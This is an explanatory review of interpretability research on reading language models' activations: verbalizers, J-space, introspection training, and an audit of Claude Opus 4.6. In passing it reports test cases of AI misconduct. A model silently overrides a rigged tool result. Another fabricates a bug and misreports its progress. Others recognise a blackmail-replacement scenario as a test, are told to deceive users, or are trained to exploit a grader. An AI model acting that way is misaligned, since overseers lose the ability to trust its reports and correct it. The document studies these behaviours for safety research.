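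Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims against the text that Opus 4.6 was reading. Many claims were false, and the proportion of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The errors were usually related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring words was more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but not consistently enough to test individual claims.

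Descriptions can become less useful even as their reconstruction score improves. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained translators for Qwen3-8B and tested them repeatedly during training. The descriptions improved early on, but then became worse at indicating when a book was written and which technique the model had used on a mathematical problem, even as the reconstruction improved. They reduced false claims by having another model reward true claims and penalise false ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

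### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to investigate Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the method's descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The model seemed to represent the user's real language as Russian. This led the team to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English and paired with answers still in the original language. This is their most convincing case because the descriptions suggested something that people could confirm without the method.

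In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and used that, and a tracing method similar to the one used on "36+59" supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the word where the model gave its answer. The team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

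The team also wanted to know whether the model recognised safety tests, since a model that does may behave differently in them. In one test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to replace it and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers examined descriptions at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any of them indicated awareness of a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in 7 of these 10 the model never said it was in a test. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests.

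Nobody can compare the measure directly with what the model believed, so the team checked whether it changed as expected. It rose when they added a pattern for "this is a test" to the activations, fell when they subtracted it, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond the same way. The checks still show that the tool detects something that differs between tests and ordinary use. By McCarthy's standard, the case for calling it a belief would be stronger if it helped predict the model's behavior, but these checks did not test that.

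### Words a model is poised to say

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published some evidence of this kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They found words such as "fake" and "fictional" represented inside Claude during safety tests. Removing these representations sometimes made the model behave badly where it had behaved well.

Their method uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when someone slightly changes each input. Here the input is the activation h at layer ℓ and word t, and the output is the last layer's activation at that word or a later one, t′. Averaged over many positions and 1,000 texts, the table for layer ℓ is

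J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Multiplying an activation by J estimates what the activation will contribute to the last layer, and the model's final step converts that estimate into a score for every word. The highest-scoring words are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. An activation might lead to a word in one text for reasons specific to that text, but averaging across texts removes most of these effects. The method gives readable results in some earlier layers where the logit lens does not.

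The table also gives a direction in the activations for each word. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the states that such small combinations of directions can express. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

To test whether a model can report these states better than its other states, the researchers made patterns for concepts much as Lindsey did and split each pattern into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped the pattern for its choice with the pattern for another item. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Swapping the other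 parts at the same strength did so 5% of the time, and never when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

This result follows partly from the method, which selects directions for their effect on words. The experiments on control are less open to that objection. The researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied, "orange" was the top word in several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". Without an instruction, the target words almost never appeared. When the researchers told the model to ignore a subject, the target word appeared less often than when they told it to think about the subject, but it still appeared. Similar instructions did not change the parts of the model's representation outside the J-space.

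The J-space also contributes to reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude represents "spider" internally before answering "8". When the researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", it answered "6". Swaps like this produced the expected answer on 70% of 50 similar prompts in Sonnet 4.5.

Other tasks bypass the J-space even when they use the same information. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This shows that a model can hold information without being able to report it. The information Claude used to write in Spanish was evidently not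 stored where its answer about the language came from.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace in neuroscience. In global workspace theory, information becomes consciously accessible when many processes in the brain can use it. They do not claim that Claude has the brain's architecture and take no position on whether it has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Their earlier exchanges with Lindsey led to some of the later experiments in Gurnee and colleagues' study.

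### Training what a model would say about itself

If a model reasons with the same representations it uses to speak, training what it would say about a situation might change how it acts in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks, stopped it at a random turn in each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

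Haiku wrote the answers itself using principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model only on these answers, not on how to continue the tasks.

The evaluation did not ask the model to reflect. One test put it in the position of an agent that had failed to find a software bug, fabricated one to report, and then had to summarise its progress. On a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), training reduced its average score from 0.25 to 0.07. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were more active in the J-space before the model wrote anything. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22. In another test, where the model's instructions were to mislead users, training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05,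 and removing 63 directions raised it to 0.23.

The result supports the claim that what a model could say and what it reasons without saying share representations. It also makes trained self-reports harder to use as measurements, because training a model to report a state may help create that state. For example, teaching a model to describe itself as honest may make it more honest.

### Readings and self-reports

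In a natural language autoencoder, a separate tool called the verbalizer describes the model's internal states. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model, but the original model does not write or see the description, and the description does not affect what the model does. A false description is therefore the verbalizer's error, not the model's. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may also add its own inferences.

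A description of a model's activations can still contain information that the model leaves out of its self-reports. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, an essay writer's native language and the period of a book. The model was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. The information was in its activations, but the model did not use it when asked directly. Descriptions may also help with a model that conceals what it knows, because training rewards the verbalizer for rebuilding the activation, not for making a good impression. None of this shows that the model knows about itself what a reader learns from the description.

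Another kind of translator, an activation oracle, answers questions about an activation after training on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction contained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes in a question's wording could shift their oracles' scores by 10 percentage points, and that the oracles could invent answers suggested by the question. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) presents a method that compares an activation with candidate phrases to identify multi-word concepts that a list of single words cannot capture. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a translator trained for one model also works on versions of that model given light further training, with little loss in reconstruction score.

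The method Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* falls between readings and self-reports. They trained models to answer questions about Llama 3.1 8B: what kind of text activates a certain feature, how replacing an activation would change the output, and which parts of a prompt affected the answer. They determined the correct answers by experiment. One of the trained models was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Training changed the copy but not the original, so strictly speaking the copy was explaining the model it had been before training.

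| Model trained to explain Llama 3.1 8B | Match with known descriptions of features | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with its activations aligned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| No trained model: copy the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

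The larger Llama is more capable, but it explained the smaller one less well than the smaller one explained itself. Li and colleagues call this advantage privileged access. But an earlier version of the small model explained it just as well, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations, not from being the same model. A model learning to explain itself also matched the lookup method in the last row with 0.8% of the data. Because the lookup method copies descriptions, this does not show that a model needs less data to explain itself than to explain another model.

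### Training a model to report its own state

Other researchers train a model to report its own internal states. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) used Lindsey's test of injected concepts on DeepSeek-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. He injected a concept only at the last word of the prompt, so the model had to carry the information into its answer. Before training, the model named the right concept in 1 of 240 trials and usually replied that an AI language model could not detect thoughts.

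He trained the model on 40 concepts at four strengths, with five ways of asking the question. Half the examples had no injection, and the right answer for those was that the model detected none. He then tested it on 20 concepts it had not been trained on. At the lowest strength, it detected and correctly named 17 of them (85%). At the highest strength, it still reported an injection 95% of the time but named only 55% of the concepts correctly. Some of its errors came from training, such as when it mistook "origami" for "lie", one of the 40 training concepts.

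The model gave no false alarms in 60 trials without an injection. Because these trials involved no concept, they differed at most in the wording of the question, so they are weaker evidence than 60 different situations would be. Fonseca Rivera argues that the reports are accurate, grounded and internal in Lindsey's sense. He does not claim that the model represents the state as its own, since it may have learned only to turn a disturbance into the most likely noun. He also did not test whether the model could tell an injection from a strange prompt.

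Hahami, Sinha and Jain found that injecting concepts into Llama 3.1 8B made it more likely to say "yes" when asked about injected thoughts. But the injections had almost exactly the same effect on its answers to unrelated questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 settings, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), they therefore avoided yes-or-no questions, and instead injected a concept into one of ten sentences and trained models to give that sentence's number.

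The training raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 1 billion weights from 9.6% to 60.6%, averaged over layers and strengths. Guessing would give 10%. The gains were smaller for models with 3 billion weights (14.4% to 34.7%) and 8 billion (16.8% to 28.3%). Training with random patterns instead of concepts raised the smallest model's accuracy only to 14.9%.

Hahami and colleagues then asked which of two sentences had the stronger injection, a question that was not part of the training. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% before training to 52.2% after it, which is about chance, since guessing would give 50%. They take the rise as evidence that the model had learned something general. Its improvement from 49.9% to 100% in its best setting is better evidence, although choosing the best of many settings would raise any model's score.

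### Revealed or installed?

Hahami and colleagues describe their training as unlocking a "latent" ability. That description fits their two larger models, which could already find the right sentence every time in the best setting before training. It is less convincing for the smallest model, which did not get above 15.4% in any setting before training. Fonseca Rivera instead describes his training as inducing the behaviour. His model also showed almost no sign of the ability beforehand, and it raised false alarms in 6.7% of trials without an injection, more often than it reported real injections.

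Both descriptions may be partly right. Rubin and colleagues' probe could find an altered sentence in OLMo's activations long before OLMo could report it, so training may teach a model to use information it already has. This would explain why training on 40 concepts, with small changes to the network, was enough for DeepSeek-7B to recognise concepts outside its training. In chat models that have learned to deny having thoughts, training may also undo that denial.

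A model can learn to report on itself without training on self-reports, as the Qwen3 model that described its preferences did. That study, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, also trained smaller models on the same choices. They learned to choose almost as well, but their reports did not become accurate, and the reports of those with 4 and 8 billion weights tended to contradict their choices. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives a simpler example. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to certain prompts with randomly chosen words. The model learned to predict these words when later asked what its first word would probably be. It may only have associated each word with its prompt, so a model can report accurately on itself without a general ability to examine itself.

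How far the reports generalise matters more to people who want to rely on them than whether the model already had the ability to make them. Learning to report injected nouns does not show that a model can report why it recommended a drug. Fonseca Rivera adds that a model that can report its states accurately could also learn to report them selectively.

### Compared with a sentence in a formal language

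The rules of the robot's language fix the meaning of its sentence KOn(striped, floor), so any two readers who know the rules will understand it the same way. A learned description uses English words, but its training doesn't fix what they mean. Suppose a verbalizer swapped the words "mouse" and "rabbit", and the reconstructor swapped them back. Denamganaï proves that a consistent relabelling like this leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, although it would mislead a person reading the descriptions. He tested for private conventions by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor from another family of translators. For Qwen2.5-7B, it did as well as the original reconstructor. For Gemma 3 12B, the original sometimes did better, so those descriptions carried some meaning that the other reconstructor did not recover. The word lists from the J-space have a related weakness, since they have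 no grammar to show how words such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" are connected.

A formal knowledge base can include a statement that it holds everything the program knows, which lets the program draw conclusions from what is missing. No translator supports such conclusions, so a model may have recognised a test even if no description mentions one. A score of 0.7 means that the translation lost some of the activation, and each description covers only one word at one layer. In a test model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the system grading its answers, a translator near the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned the grading system, but translators two thirds of the way through did not. The J-space is even less complete, because it leaves out most of the activation and any concept without a single-word name.

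Deleting a description of a model's internal state doesn't change the model, whereas deleting a sentence from a knowledge base changes what the program can conclude. To make an edit affect the model, researchers have to translate the edited description back into numbers and add the difference to the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this while Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that it had planned to end with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, and the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. In another experiment, they changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalized", and the model chose odd numbers more often. These edits show that descriptions can capture something the model uses, but editing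 a description changes the model's behavior much less directly and reliably than editing a sentence changes a program that reasons with it.

A reader can check a formal derivation line by line. When a description of a model's activation makes claims about the conversation, the reader can compare them with the conversation, but there is no similar record for checking claims about the model's processing. Denamganaï tested how well these descriptions help another model tell a true account of a conversation from false versions with one or two details altered. On a scale where 0% means no better than using a description of a different conversation and 100% means perfect, descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while the conversation itself scored 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better at showing which of several different conversations an activation came from.

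Denamganaï also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which nobody can tell from the conversation alone. He checked by rerunning the model without the hint. A simple probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations of both models, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers learned little from them about whether it had affected the answer.
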